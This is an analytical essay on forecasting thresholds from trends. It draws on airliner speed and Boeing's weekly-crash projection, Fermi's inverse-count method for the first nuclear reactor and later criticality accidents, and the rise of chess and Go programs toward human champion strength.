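The National Materials Advisory Board noted in 1971 that the new wide-body airliners should have been flying at Mach 2 based on the speed trend alone. Their buyers cared more about the cost of moving a ton one mile, and the aircraft followed the trend in ton-miles per hour instead. Figures from the Office of Technology Assessment show the same pattern for passengers.

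| Aircraft | Introduced | Seats | Cruising speed | Seat-miles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 21 | 180 mph | 3,780 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 122 | 525 mph | 64,050 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 405 | 575 mph | 232,875 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 90 | 1,300 mph | 117,000 |

Airliner productivity, measured in seat-miles per hour, doubled every 5.4 years between the DC-3 and the 707, and every 6.4 years between the 707 and the 747. Concorde extended the speed trend but produced only half as many seat-miles per hour as the 747. Productivity was a better trend than speed for forecasting what airlines would buy, though it has also levelled off. The Airbus A380, which entered service in 2007, produced only about a third more seat-miles per hour than the original 747, and Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021.

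Murthy and Staib (1984), in *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes*, compared the performance of eight models for forecasting aircraft speed. A simple example shows how much the choice of model can matter. An exponential curve through the Tri-Motor and the 707 gives 930 mph for 1970 and about 13,000 mph for 2026. An S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points, with a ceiling at the speed of sound, gives 608 mph for 1970 and never passes 660 mph. The logistic forecast is much closer to the speed of ordinary airliners, but its ceiling is an assumption, and applying it to all aircraft would have ruled out Concorde.

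### Supersonic projects in 2025 and 2026

No supersonic airliner is in service in 2026. The American company Boom Supersonic flew XB-1, a small test aircraft, faster than sound in January 2025. Boom plans an airliner called Overture for 60 to 80 passengers and has aimed to carry its first passengers around 2030. In December 2025 it raised $300 million for a power generator based on Overture's engine. It intends to sell the generator to data centres to help pay for the airliner.

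In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban on overland supersonic flight within 180 days and replace it with limits on noise. The order also called for a proposed certification standard by December 2026 and a final one by June 2027. NASA's X-59, a research aircraft shaped to turn the sonic boom into a quieter thump, first flew in October 2025. NASA plans to fly it over American towns and ask residents about the noise, so that regulators can decide how loud a supersonic aircraft may be.

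Boom proposes to avoid the problem over land by flying more slowly. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so a shock wave from high altitude bends upwards as it descends. If the aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. Boom expects this to work in suitable weather at speeds up to about Mach 1.3, roughly 50% faster than today's airliners. Over the sea, Overture is meant to cruise at Mach 1.7, which is still slower than Concorde.

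## The forecast of one airliner crash a week

Airlines kept adding flights after airliners stopped getting faster. If the risk of each flight stays the same, more flights mean more crashes. In its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997), the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security cited Boeing's projection, based on this reasoning, that an airliner would crash somewhere in the world "almost weekly" by 2015 unless the global accident rate fell.

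President Clinton had set up the commission in July 1996, days after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island and killed all 230 people on board. Vice President Al Gore chaired it.

### Reconstructing the forecast

The trend quantity is the number of crashes a year, which has two factors:

crashes per year = accident rate × departures per year

The commission did not show Boeing's calculation, but Earl Weener, a safety engineer at the company, published figures that nearly reproduce it. *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (Weener, 1992) gives a worldwide rate of about 1.5 hull losses per million flights, which had hardly changed in 15 years. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or causes damage that the owner never repairs. *Integrated Safety System Design and Future Developments of Large Commercial Airplanes* (Weener, 1998) forecasts that airline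 fleets would double over the next 20 years, growing 3.5% a year.

Boeing's cumulative totals imply roughly 15 million departures in 1996, so a rate of 1.5 hull losses per million departures gives 22 or 23 a year. If departures grew as fast as the fleet, they would reach 29 million in 2015. The same rate would give about 43 hull losses that year, or one every eight and a half days.

Counting from 1996, crashes would reach 52 a year after ln(52/22.5)/g years, where g is the annual growth rate of departures. If departures grew at the same rate as the fleet, that would take 24 years, until 2020. Passenger traffic was growing faster. The Los Angeles Times' *World Airlines Meet to Discuss Safety* reported that the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, expected traffic to double by 2010. If departures had grown at that pace, about 5% a year, the date would have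 been 2013. Boeing's date of 2015 falls between the two.

IATA also feared a major jet crash every week, but doubling the traffic would not lead to that many. IATA counted 19 aircraft losses in 1996, and twice that is 38. Only 12 of the 19 involved deaths, so at a constant rate there would have been about 23 fatal crashes a year even by 2015, the last year of Boeing's forecast. The weekly figure makes sense only as a count of hull losses, including those in which nobody died.

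Other forecasters made similar projections. Time's *Our Regularly Scheduled Crash* reported an earlier Boeing analysis in which fatal hull losses rose from about 13 a year in the 1980s to between 20 and 25 by 2005. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a study by Congress's audit office, projected that fatal commercial accidents in the United States would rise from six a year to nine by 2007. But Aviation Week's *Airclaims Unconvinced That Hull Losses Will Grow With Traffic* reported that Airclaims, a company that tracked aviation losses, doubted that more traffic would mean more losses.

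### The 80% target and the safety team

The commission called for cutting the US fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. That meant a reduction of about 15% a year, although the commission said the rate had been flat for two decades.

In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, describes its method in AeroSafety World (2007). For each type of accident, one team studied well-documented crashes, looked for points where someone could have prevented them, and scored possible remedies. Another team then rejected remedies that were too expensive, too slow or technically unworkable.

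The analysts found 106 possible remedies for flights into terrain and 292 for loss of control. By October 2007 CAST had reduced all its lists to 65 projects and completed 40 of them. Membership was voluntary, but CAST expected every member to support a project once the members had agreed on it. The team estimated the cost at $540 million over 13 years, and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year.

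The best-known technical measure was a better terrain warning. In a "controlled flight into terrain", the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or the sea without realising it. These accidents and those involving loss of control together accounted for over 70% of airline deaths in the five years before the commission reported. US airliners had carried ground proximity warnings since the 1970s, and Weener shows that American terrain collisions fell from several a year to none for a time. But the early equipment mainly measured the distance to the ground directly below, so it could warn too late when a mountain rose steeply ahead.

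The enhanced system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, so it can warn the crew about high ground further along the route. In January 1997 the Defense Department agreed to release a version of its global elevation data for this purpose. Airlines began installing the equipment before the FAA required it in March 2000. AviationPros' *U.S. on Pace to Cut Accidents by 80%* also credits simpler approach paths to airports and computer analysis of data from thousands of routine flights a day, which can reveal a risky habit before it causes a crash.

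### Did the United States meet its target?

The ten years ended in September 2007. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported that the fatal accident rate had fallen by about 65%, from one accident in nearly 2 million departures to one in about 4.5 million, though those rounded frequencies imply a fall of somewhat under 60%. CAST's own figure of 73% came from a model in which the team weighted past accidents by severity and estimated how much of that risk its projects would have removed.

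The starting point also makes the improvement look larger. The FAA measured progress from 1994–1996, and US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997, a run that Matthews calls unusual. The rate would probably have fallen from that peak even without new safety measures. The commission gave a rate of 0.3 accidents per million departures, or one in 3.3 million. Compared with that rate, one in 4.5 million is a fall of only about a quarter, although the two rates may not cover exactly the same flights.

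Because there are so few accidents, the rate also depends on which years are counted. GAO found fewer than one fatal accident per 5 million flights from 2002 to 2005, a lower rate than the one at the deadline.

### Worldwide crashes in 2015 and since

The worldwide series comes mainly from Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). It covers jets above 60,000 pounds, except those built in Russia and China, and leaves out accidents caused by sabotage or other hostile acts. The departures and rates below are partly estimates from Boeing's totals.

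| Period | Departures per year | Hull losses per year | Hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, at the rate Weener gave | 15 million | 22 to 23 | 1.5 |
| 2015, as forecast with a flat rate | 29 million | 43 | 1.5 |
| 2006–2015, actual average | 23 million | 16 | 0.7 |
| 2016–2025, actual average | 28 million | 8 | 0.3 |
| 2025, actual | 33 million | 6 | 0.2 |

The 2016 edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary* lists ten hull losses in 2015 up to 29 October, about one a month. It lists one fatal accident in those months, a collision between a Boeing 737 and a small jet that killed the seven people on the small jet. Boeing's definition of an accident excludes the deliberate crash of an Airbus by a Germanwings co-pilot in March, which killed 150 people, and the bombing of a Russian airliner over Sinai on 31 October, which killed 224. Adding both makes 12 losses in ten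 months, still far fewer than one a week.

Three of the six hull losses in 2025 were fatal, including the collision between a regional jet and an Army helicopter near Washington. Boeing left out Air India Flight 171, which crashed that June and killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet categorized the accident. With that crash included, there were seven hull losses and four fatal accidents.

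### Traffic and risk, taken separately

Ten hull losses in ten months correspond to 12 a year, so the forecast of 43 was too high by a factor of 3.6. Nearly all of the error came from the accident rate, which fell from 1.5 to about 0.44 per million departures, a factor of 3.4. The forecast of 29 million departures was too high by a factor of only 1.07, since departures reached about 27 million in 2015, judging by Boeing's ten-year totals.

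Fleet growth was a good basis for forecasting departures. Departures grew by 3.1% a year, close to the 3.5% that Weener's doubling implies. Passenger numbers roughly doubled between 1996 and 2010, as IATA had expected, but departures rose only by about half because airlines used larger aircraft and filled more of the seats. Applying passenger growth to departures would have given a forecast of 38 million for 2015, which is 40% too high.

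The US traffic forecasts were less accurate. GAO used an FAA projection that commercial aircraft would fly 24 million hours in 2007. They actually flew about 20 million, largely because traffic fell after the attacks of September 2001.

### Was the accident rate already falling?

The forecast assumed a constant accident rate, so it would be self-defeating if it helped to lower that rate. This explanation would be weaker if the rate was already falling in 1997, but there is little sign that it was. In 1992, Weener expected a gradual decline as newer aircraft replaced older ones. A few years later, FlightGlobal's *Hull-loss accident rate climbing* reported his warning that the rate of hull losses had started to rise, and in 1998 he described it as roughly constant over 15 years. GAO found that the fatal accident rate of large US airlines had been fairly steady for three decades.

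A study funded by the FAA and Transport Canada found that the accident rate fell markedly between 1968 and 2007. That period includes both the improvement of the early jets and the decade after the commission, so the overall fall doesn't show that the rate was falling in the mid-1990s.

IATA aimed to halve the hull loss rate. The rates labelled on its chart *Western-built Jet Traffic and Hull Loss Rates 1995-2004* range from 0.78 to 1.34 per million flights, all above its goal of 0.65. By Boeing's count, airlines lost about 16 jets a year from 2006 to 2015 in fatal and non-fatal accidents combined. That is fewer than the 20 to 25 fatal losses a year that Time reported as the forecast for 2005.

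### How much credit the response deserves

Some of the later improvement would have come anyway as airlines replaced old aircraft. Over their service lives, the original 737s had 1.76 hull losses per million departures, the versions introduced in the 1980s had 0.88, and those from the late 1990s had 0.16. These figures exaggerate the effect of design, because the newest of these versions also flew in years with better training, airports and air traffic control. Airlines had also been buying safer models before 1997, but the overall rate had not changed much.

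Terrain warnings are the clearest success. Only one of the 31 fatal accidents in Boeing's count for 2016–2025 was a controlled flight into terrain, although this had been one of the two main causes of airline deaths in the 1990s. Newer aircraft alone are unlikely to have reduced this type of accident so much more than others.

CAST's contribution is harder to isolate. If its American projects had been the main cause, North American airlines should have improved more than others. But between 1996–2005 and 2016–2025, the fatal accident rate fell by 70% for airlines in North and Central America and the Caribbean, compared with 73% in Europe and the North Atlantic region and 88% in Asia and the Pacific. This comparison is somewhat unfair to CAST, because other countries adopted its measures (China committed to 27 of them) and because airlines in Asia started from a higher rate and had more room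 to improve.

Flying's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?* credits CAST with a 74% reduction in the airline fatal accident rate but finds no significant improvement in general aviation, which is mostly private flying and had a similar joint committee. A committee alone was evidently not enough. Airlines could train their crews to a common standard and pay for new equipment across a fleet, whereas private owners make these decisions individually.

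Even if the safety measures caused most of the fall, the forecast was only one reason for adopting them. The Flight Safety Foundation had started a campaign against terrain accidents in 1993. Airlines were already introducing the enhanced warnings voluntarily when the commission reported, and the American crashes of 1994–1996 would have created pressure to act even without a projection for 2015. The commission, IATA and GAO all used the forecast to argue that an unchanged accident rate, however low, would not be good enough. The forecast was probably self-defeating to some degree, but nobody can say how many projects would have gone ahead without that argument.

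### Scoring a forecast that begins with "unless"

Boeing projected weekly crashes in 2015 if the accident rate did not fall. The Los Angeles Times' *Tougher Security, Safety Rules for Airlines Proposed* included that condition when it reported the warning. The rate did fall, so the absence of weekly crashes in 2015 does not show that the calculation was wrong.

The calculation can still be tested by applying the old rate to the traffic that followed. The 27 million departures of 2015 would have produced about 40 hull losses, or one every nine days. The 33.1 million of 2025 would have produced 50, or one every 7.4 days. "Almost weekly" was a fair description for 2015, and losses would have reached 52 a year shortly after 2025. The supersonic airliner forecasts failed a comparable test because they were wrong about operating costs as well as sales.

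Making a forecast conditional can also make a poor forecast look better than it is. If there had been good reason in 1997 to expect the accident rate to fall, a projection that assumed a flat rate would have been arithmetically correct but would have described an unlikely future. Boeing's assumption was reasonable because the rate had been flat for the previous two decades, though Airclaims was still right to doubt that losses would grow with traffic.

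Weener's 1992 paper handled this better than the commission's single sentence because it showed how much improvement was needed. It plotted the expected accident rate next to the lower rate that would keep the number of accidents from rising. With departures growing by 3.1% a year, the rate had to fall by about 3% a year to hold the number of accidents level. Between 1996 and 2015 it fell by about 6% a year.

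## The first nuclear reactor

A nuclear reactor's behaviour changes abruptly at a certain point, whereas nothing about air travel does when crashes reach one a week. A chain reaction dies out below that point and grows without outside help above it. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues first crossed it on 2 December 1942 with Chicago Pile-1, a stack of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. They had taken measurements as the stack grew, and could tell to within about one layer how high it had to be.

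### Why neutron counts rise near the threshold

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while the rest escape or are absorbed by the surrounding material. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is 0.9, then 1,000 neutrons produce 900, those produce 810, and every chain eventually dies out. If k is 1.1, they produce 1,100, then 1,210. A reactor is critical when k equals 1. A larger reactor loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so k rises as the reactor grows.

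A pile below the threshold still contains neutrons if something keeps supplying them. Suppose a source adds S neutrons in each generation. The population then consists of the newest S neutrons, the kS descendants of the previous batch, the k²S descendants of the one before that, and so on:

S + kS + k²S + … = S/(1 − k)

*Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, a page from a US Department of Energy (DOE) training handbook, gives an example with 100 source neutrons per generation and k = 0.6. The total number of neutrons rises from 100 to 160, 196 and 218, and levels off at 250, or 2.5 times the source. At k = 0.986, the total levels off at 71 times the source, according to DOE's *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication*. This final level doubles each time the gap between k and 1 halves.

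The count is hard to extrapolate because it grows towards infinity. Its inverse is proportional to 1 − k, which falls to zero at the threshold, so the experimenter plots the inverse and extends the line to the axis. The source strength is usually unknown, so DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* uses the ratio of a reference count, taken at the start of the experiment, to the current count. A different reference count would stretch the graph vertically but not move the zero.

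The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter adds blocks of fuel around a neutron source and counts neutrons at each stage.

| Blocks | Counts per minute | Starting count ÷ current count | Forecast from the last two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | – |
| 50 | 200 | 0.50 | critical at 100 blocks |
| 75 | 400 | 0.25 | critical at 100 blocks |
| 90 | 1,000 | 0.10 | critical at 100 blocks |

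The first 50 blocks raise the count rate by 100 counts a minute and the next 40 raise it by 800, but the inverse of the count rate falls by the same amount with each block. Plots of real measurements usually curve, because equal amounts of fuel do not raise the multiplication factor, k, by equal amounts.

### Building Chicago Pile-1

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes a roughly spherical pile that would have needed about 75 layers of graphite bricks, each just over four inches thick. Every other layer held lumps of uranium or uranium oxide. The team had only about six tons of uranium metal, and its graphite varied in purity, so it put the best materials near the centre. It also built the pile inside a tent of rubberised balloon cloth so that it could pump out the air if the pile would not otherwise become critical.

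The team began stacking the pile on 16 November. A neutron counter in the 11th layer gave frequent readings, and every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile. Neutrons made the foil radioactive, and its activity the next morning showed how intense they had been. Well before the pile reached the critical layer, the team inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Once a day they carefully removed the strips to check how close the pile was to becoming critical.

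Fermi's neutron source was the uranium itself, which emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so each new layer strengthened the source as well as raising k. He therefore could not just plot the inverse of the foil's activity, and corrected for the growing source with an effective radius R, the radius of a sphere that would behave like the unfinished pile. If the materials were just good enough for k = 1 in an infinitely large pile, the activity A at the centre would grow in proportion to R², so R²/A would stay constant. With better materials, R²/A falls as the pile grows and reaches zero when the pile becomes critical.

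The first three columns below are Fermi's. The last two show where a straight line through each reading and the one above it would reach zero, with and without his correction.

| Layers | Foil activity A | R²/A | Critical layer from R²/A | Critical layer from 1/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 | 29.0 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 | 41.1 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
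| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 | 53.7 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 | 55.7 |

Fermi's curve reached zero at about the 56th layer. The team built up to the 57th, which he describes as about one layer beyond the critical size. With all the cadmium removed, the reproduction factor k was about 1.0006.

His correction mattered most early on. At 25 layers, the forecast from the plain inverse was off by 27 layers and the corrected forecast by fewer than nine, but the two agreed near the threshold. Every forecast in the table put the threshold too early, which was the safer error because it made the builders cautious sooner than necessary.

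To turn the number of layers given by the plot into a date, the builders also needed their rate of work. They laid 57 layers in 16 days, or about 3.6 a day, and at that pace the forecast available at layer 36 was less than two days early. The builders controlled both this rate and the exact moment the pile became critical, because it could not do so while the cadmium was inside.

### The forecast made before construction

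The team had also estimated the critical size in advance by testing smaller stacks. For infinitely large piles, these tests gave k values of 1.07 for uranium metal and 1.03 to 1.04 for the oxide, depending on the graphite. The US government's official 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, says the pile became critical at three quarters of the height required by the most cautious estimates.

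Most of that gap was deliberate margin. Fermi concluded that the tests had underestimated k by only 0.003 or 0.004. His figures imply that the materials, as tested, needed an effective radius of 367 cm, but the finished pile measured 355 cm. The radius was growing by about 4 cm per layer at the end, so the tests were off by roughly three layers.

Even a small error in k would noticeably change the calculated critical size, because the pile needed a k only slightly above 1. The inverse plot avoided this problem by using measurements of the approach to criticality in the pile itself, which already included the effect of any impurities in the graphite.

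### 1 and 2 December

On the afternoon of 1 December, tests showed that the pile was quickly nearing critical size, according to *Computations Forecast Success*. Shortly after the four o'clock shift change, the builders placed the last layer. They left the cadmium in overnight.

The next day they withdrew all the strips except one and drew that one out in stages. *Assembly for the Test* recounts that Fermi pointed to the place on the recorder's graph where the line would level off after one of these steps. A few minutes later the pen reached that point and rose no further. He kept making such predictions through the morning. Allardice and Trapnell base their account of the day in *The First Reactor* (1982) on what participants told them, so hindsight may have shaped some details. The recorder's chart is firmer evidence, and it shows the exponential growth that began once k passed 1. The automatic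 safety rods ended the run at about half a watt.

### Why the method worked

Some writers use Chicago Pile-1 as an analogy for runaway progress in AI. Its threshold came from theory. In any reactor, k = 1 separates dying chain reactions from growing ones, so nobody had to judge how high the neutron count must be before it mattered. Theory also gave the shape of the curve near that point. Brent's line for factoring records had only partial theoretical support, and the curve of vehicle speeds had none.

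The quantity measured in the pile also responded to how near the threshold was. The foil's activity nearly tripled between layers 51 and 54, so an error in the early forecasts became easier to see as the builders came closer, when they most needed to correct it. By contrast, a chip's half-pitch shrinks in the same way whether the next named generation is one year away or ten, and a thermometer reading of 1.4 °C does not indicate that 1.5 °C is close.

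They could also approach the threshold in small steps and reverse them. Near the end, each layer added only about 0.001 to k, judging by the growth in effective radius, and any single cadmium strip was enough to bring the pile back below the threshold. Airlines could not test supersonic travel in such small steps, because they had to order whole aircraft before they knew whether passengers would pay.

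Delayed neutrons made crossing the threshold safe. More than 99% of the neutrons from fission appear almost at once. In a graphite pile, a generation of these takes about a thousandth of a second, so with k at 1.0006 the number of neutrons would double in about 1,150 generations, or just over a second, if they all appeared that quickly. But fragments of the split nuclei release the remaining 0.65% or so after delays of up to a minute or more. As long as k exceeds 1 by less than this share, the reaction can't grow without the delayed neutrons, which slows its growth. Fermi measured a doubling time of about a minute with all the cadmium out. When one control rod was 1 cm from its critical position, the intensity took hours to change much, and the operators found the pile easy to steady by hand.

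Above a k of about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the growth, which is then too fast for anyone to react. The pile's maximum k was 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way through the narrow margin between 1 and that threshold.

### How an inverse plot can mislead

In *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*, Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021) explain that experimenters still use Fermi's method. In its simple form, the method works only if the source, the detector's efficiency and the detector's view of the assembly stay the same, because the count rate depends on these as well as on multiplication.

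A badly placed detector can make the curve bend late. If it is close to the neutron source, it counts many neutrons that come straight from the source, regardless of k. Suppose that in the invented example above, a second detector picks up 900 of these a minute on top of the counts in the table. Its readings are 1,000, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,900, and the inverse falls from 1 to 0.91, 0.77 and 0.53. The successive forecasts are 550 blocks, about 210 and about 120, although the true figure is 100. An experimenter who relied on this detector after 75 blocks would expect to need nearly 140 more, when only 25 more would make the assembly critical. Using several detectors in different places and acting on the forecast with the fewest blocks reduces this risk.

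Taking a reading too soon has the same effect. Fermi noted that when k is just below 1, the intensity takes a long time to reach its final level. A count made before then is too low, so its inverse is too high and the forecast puts the critical point too late. At the Hanford plutonium works in November 1951, experimenters withdrew a cadmium rod from a vessel of plutonium solution in steps without waiting long enough between them. The reaction ran away and forced some of the solution out through the seals, though nobody was injured.

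Forecasts are also less accurate when they are made further from the threshold. In 1944 and 1945, physicists at Los Alamos, the US bomb laboratory, measured neutron multiplication in small spheres of enriched uranium as new metal arrived. The largest weighed 14 to 15 kg, less than a third of the critical mass without a surrounding neutron reflector. Hutchinson and colleagues later used these measurements to estimate the critical mass of pure uranium-235. Estimates from the smaller spheres varied widely, while the two based on the largest spheres averaged 50.8 kg. A modern calculation gives 46.4 kg, so even that average was almost 10% too high, a dangerous error because the metal would become critical sooner than predicted.

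### A step that was too large

An accurate warning does not help if no one can stop the next step. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks by hand around a 6.2 kg plutonium sphere at Los Alamos. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the metal, so each one raised k. As he held the last brick over the stack, his counters showed that adding it would take the assembly past the threshold. He began to pull it away but dropped it onto the centre.

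That one 4.4 kg brick raised k beyond the range in which delayed neutrons slow the growth. Daghlian pushed it off quickly, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation and died 28 days later. He had no safeguards like those at Chicago, where the last step was a rod that the operators could move by a centimetre, and other rods would drop in automatically if the intensity rose too far.

Louis Slotin, one of his colleagues, died after another accident with the same plutonium in May 1946. Los Alamos then moved these experiments to a separate site and required operators to run them remotely unless it would take several unlikely, independent failures at once to make the assembly critical. Operators had to forecast the critical point from readings taken below it, add material slowly enough for a person to respond, and have two independent devices that could stop the reaction. Hutchinson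 and colleagues count only one fatal accident in such experiments in the United States since those rules came in.

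## Computer chess and Go against the human champions

Fermi knew from theory that his pile would become critical at k = 1. The threshold for a game-playing program is the strength of the best human player, which can't be derived from theory. But chess has an unusually good measure of strength, so forecasters could put programs and champions on the same scale and estimate when the programs would catch up.

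### Ratings and search depth

Chess players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 gives 76% and 400 gives 91%. Beginners start around 800, and the highest human rating is 2,882. Only differences matter, so ratings from separate groups of players can drift apart.

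A chess program looks ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies, then scores the positions it reaches. Each extra half-move, or level, multiplies the work by five, even for programs that skip hopeless lines, according to *a short history of computer chess*. It describes how Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built a special machine, Belle, which examined 180,000 positions a second when supercomputers examined 5,000. At a factor of five per level, examining 36 times as many positions should add just over two levels. Belle reached eight or nine levels, compared with seven for the supercomputers.

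Thompson measured how much searching deeper improved Belle's play by matching versions of the program that differed only in how many levels ahead they searched. In his first experiment, in the late 1970s, the three-level version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-level version, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-level version. By the Elo formula, those scores correspond to rating gaps of about 240 and 170 points. He then had every pair of versions from four to nine levels play 20 games, and calculated ratings from all 300 games.

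| Levels searched | Rating | Gain from the last level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,235 | – |
| 5 | 1,570 | 335 |
| 6 | 1,826 | 256 |
| 7 | 2,031 | 205 |
| 8 | 2,208 | 177 |
| 9 | 2,328 | 120 |

If an extra level of search depth requires 5.5 times as much computation, it takes about two and a half doublings of speed. The gain per doubling therefore fell from about 136 points to 49. Games between near-identical programs may also exaggerate the benefit of depth, because the deeper version examines everything the other does and a little more.

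Search depth still mattered more than many AI researchers expected. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) recounts how Belle beat Chaos, a program that examined fewer, more carefully chosen moves, in a playoff for the 1980 computer championship. Faster computers could evidently make up for missing chess knowledge, and the trend in computing speed was already well known.

### Five forecasts for chess

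| Forecaster | Forecast | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | a program will be world champion within ten years | judgement | 29 years too early |
| David Levy, 1968 | no program will beat him in a match by 1978 | judgement | correct |
| Monroe Newborn, late 1970s | 100 points per doubling of speed, which implies about 1992 | trend | 5 years too early |
| Deep Thought team, 1990 | its next machine may beat the champion as early as 1992 | trend and its own plans | 5 years too early |
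| Ray Kurzweil, 1990 | a program will beat the champion by about 1998 | trend | 1 year too late |

Simon and Newell, two founders of AI research, had no series of computer chess ratings to extend. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, uses a rough rating of 800 for a program from 1957. A champion of that period would have rated about 2,700, so the ten-year forecast required a gain of 190 points a year. At 50 points a year, close to the later pace, a program would have reached the champion's rating in 1995.

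Levy, a Scottish chess master, made his forecast as a bet with John McCarthy and other AI researchers. The forecast gave only an earliest date for crossing the threshold, which is easier to get right than the date of the crossing itself. *Chess and Informatics* records that he won the deciding match in 1978 against the program Chess 4.7 but lost one game, the first a computer had won against a master. Levy finally lost a match to the computer Deep Thought in December 1989.

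The 1992 date beside Newborn's name is calculated from his rule; he did not announce it himself. Chess 4.9, the best program of 1978, had a rating of about 2,040, and the world champion, Anatoly Karpov, had 2,725. Under Newborn's rule, closing that gap would take nearly seven doublings of computer speed, or 14 years if speed doubled every two years. Thompson's experiments suggested a later date, because ratings rose by less as programs searched deeper.

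Kurzweil, an inventor and author, estimated that programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human's rating stayed level. His date was the most accurate of the five, but it implies a starting rating of about 2,440 in 1990, below what Deep Thought had already reached.

### The extrapolation from 1988

A forecaster in 1988 could have used the following ratings. They mix estimates with official US ratings, which ran somewhat higher than international ones.

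| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | 800 |
| 1967 | Mac Hack | 1,400 to 1,500 |
| 1978 | Chess 4.9 | 2,040 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,200 |
| 1988 | HiTech | 2,400 |
| late 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,550 |

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had a rating of 2,750 at the start of 1988. HiTech's rating implies that computers had gained 36 points a year since 1978. At that pace, they would close the remaining 350-point gap in 9.7 years, by early 1998. Deep Thought, which appeared later in 1988, raised the gain to 51 points a year and narrowed the gap to 200 points, which computers would close in four years, by 1992.

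One new program moved the predicted date by more than five years, and the forecast that left out the strongest program was more accurate. A random-walk forecast, like those Farmer and Lafond made for technology costs, would have started from Deep Thought and been five years early. Kasparov also gained 45 rating points between 1988 and 1997, which delayed the crossing by about a year.

### Deep Blue and the second crossing

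The Deep Thought team moved to IBM and built Deep Blue. Kasparov beat it 4–2 in February 1996 and lost to an improved version 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Given his ratings at the time, those scores correspond to a playing strength of about 2,655 in the first match and 2,850 in the second. Each match had only six games, so the estimates could easily be off by 100 points.

Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second, and Deep Blue examined about 200 million in 1997. Speed had doubled 8.2 times and the rating had risen by about 300 points, or 37 points per doubling. The team had expected a machine that examined a billion positions a second to reach a rating of 3,400, which would have required about 80 points per doubling. Even at 37 points per doubling, such a machine would have been stronger than Kasparov. The 1992 date was wrong mainly because the hardware took longer to build than planned.

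AI Impacts points out that winning one match did not prove Deep Blue had a higher rating than Kasparov. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs on standard hardware, and its top program passed the highest human rating only in 2006, with 2,902 against 2,851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* dates this crossing to 2005. Its series begins at 1,631 in 1984, and *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found steady gains of 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. At that rate, a rating of 1,631 in 1984 would reach 2,851 in 2008. This forecast could not have been made in 1988, however, because the rate is based partly on data from after Deep Blue.

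IBM's special chips brought the match victory over the human champion forward by eight or nine years compared with programs on ordinary computers. Winning depended on reaching a certain playing strength, and one company could reach it early by spending more.

The chess trend on standard computers was very regular. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of previous progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years and coincided with both a new program and faster test computers.

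Better software also contributed. Grace notes that the best program of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best of 2006 on the same hardware. She also doubts Levy and Newborn's estimate that hardware added 200 points for every extra level between 1978 and 1989, because it would attribute almost none of the improvement to software. Forecasters could project the steady improvement in hardware, but the rating trend they extended included gains from both hardware and software.

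### Why Go had no such trend

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and judging who was ahead was much harder for programs in Go. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* (computer-go.info) reports that faster processors hardly improved Go programs from about 2000 to 2006.

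Monte Carlo tree search changed that in 2006. The program plays many simulated games from the current position to the end and counts how often each move leads to a win, so it no longer needs a reliable rule for judging unfinished positions. The best-known version, UCT, chooses the next move to simulate by the highest value of

w/n + c·√(ln N/n)

where w is the number of wins in n simulations of that move, N is the total number of simulations and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has rarely tried. More processors meant more simulations, and Grace found that each doubling added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels.

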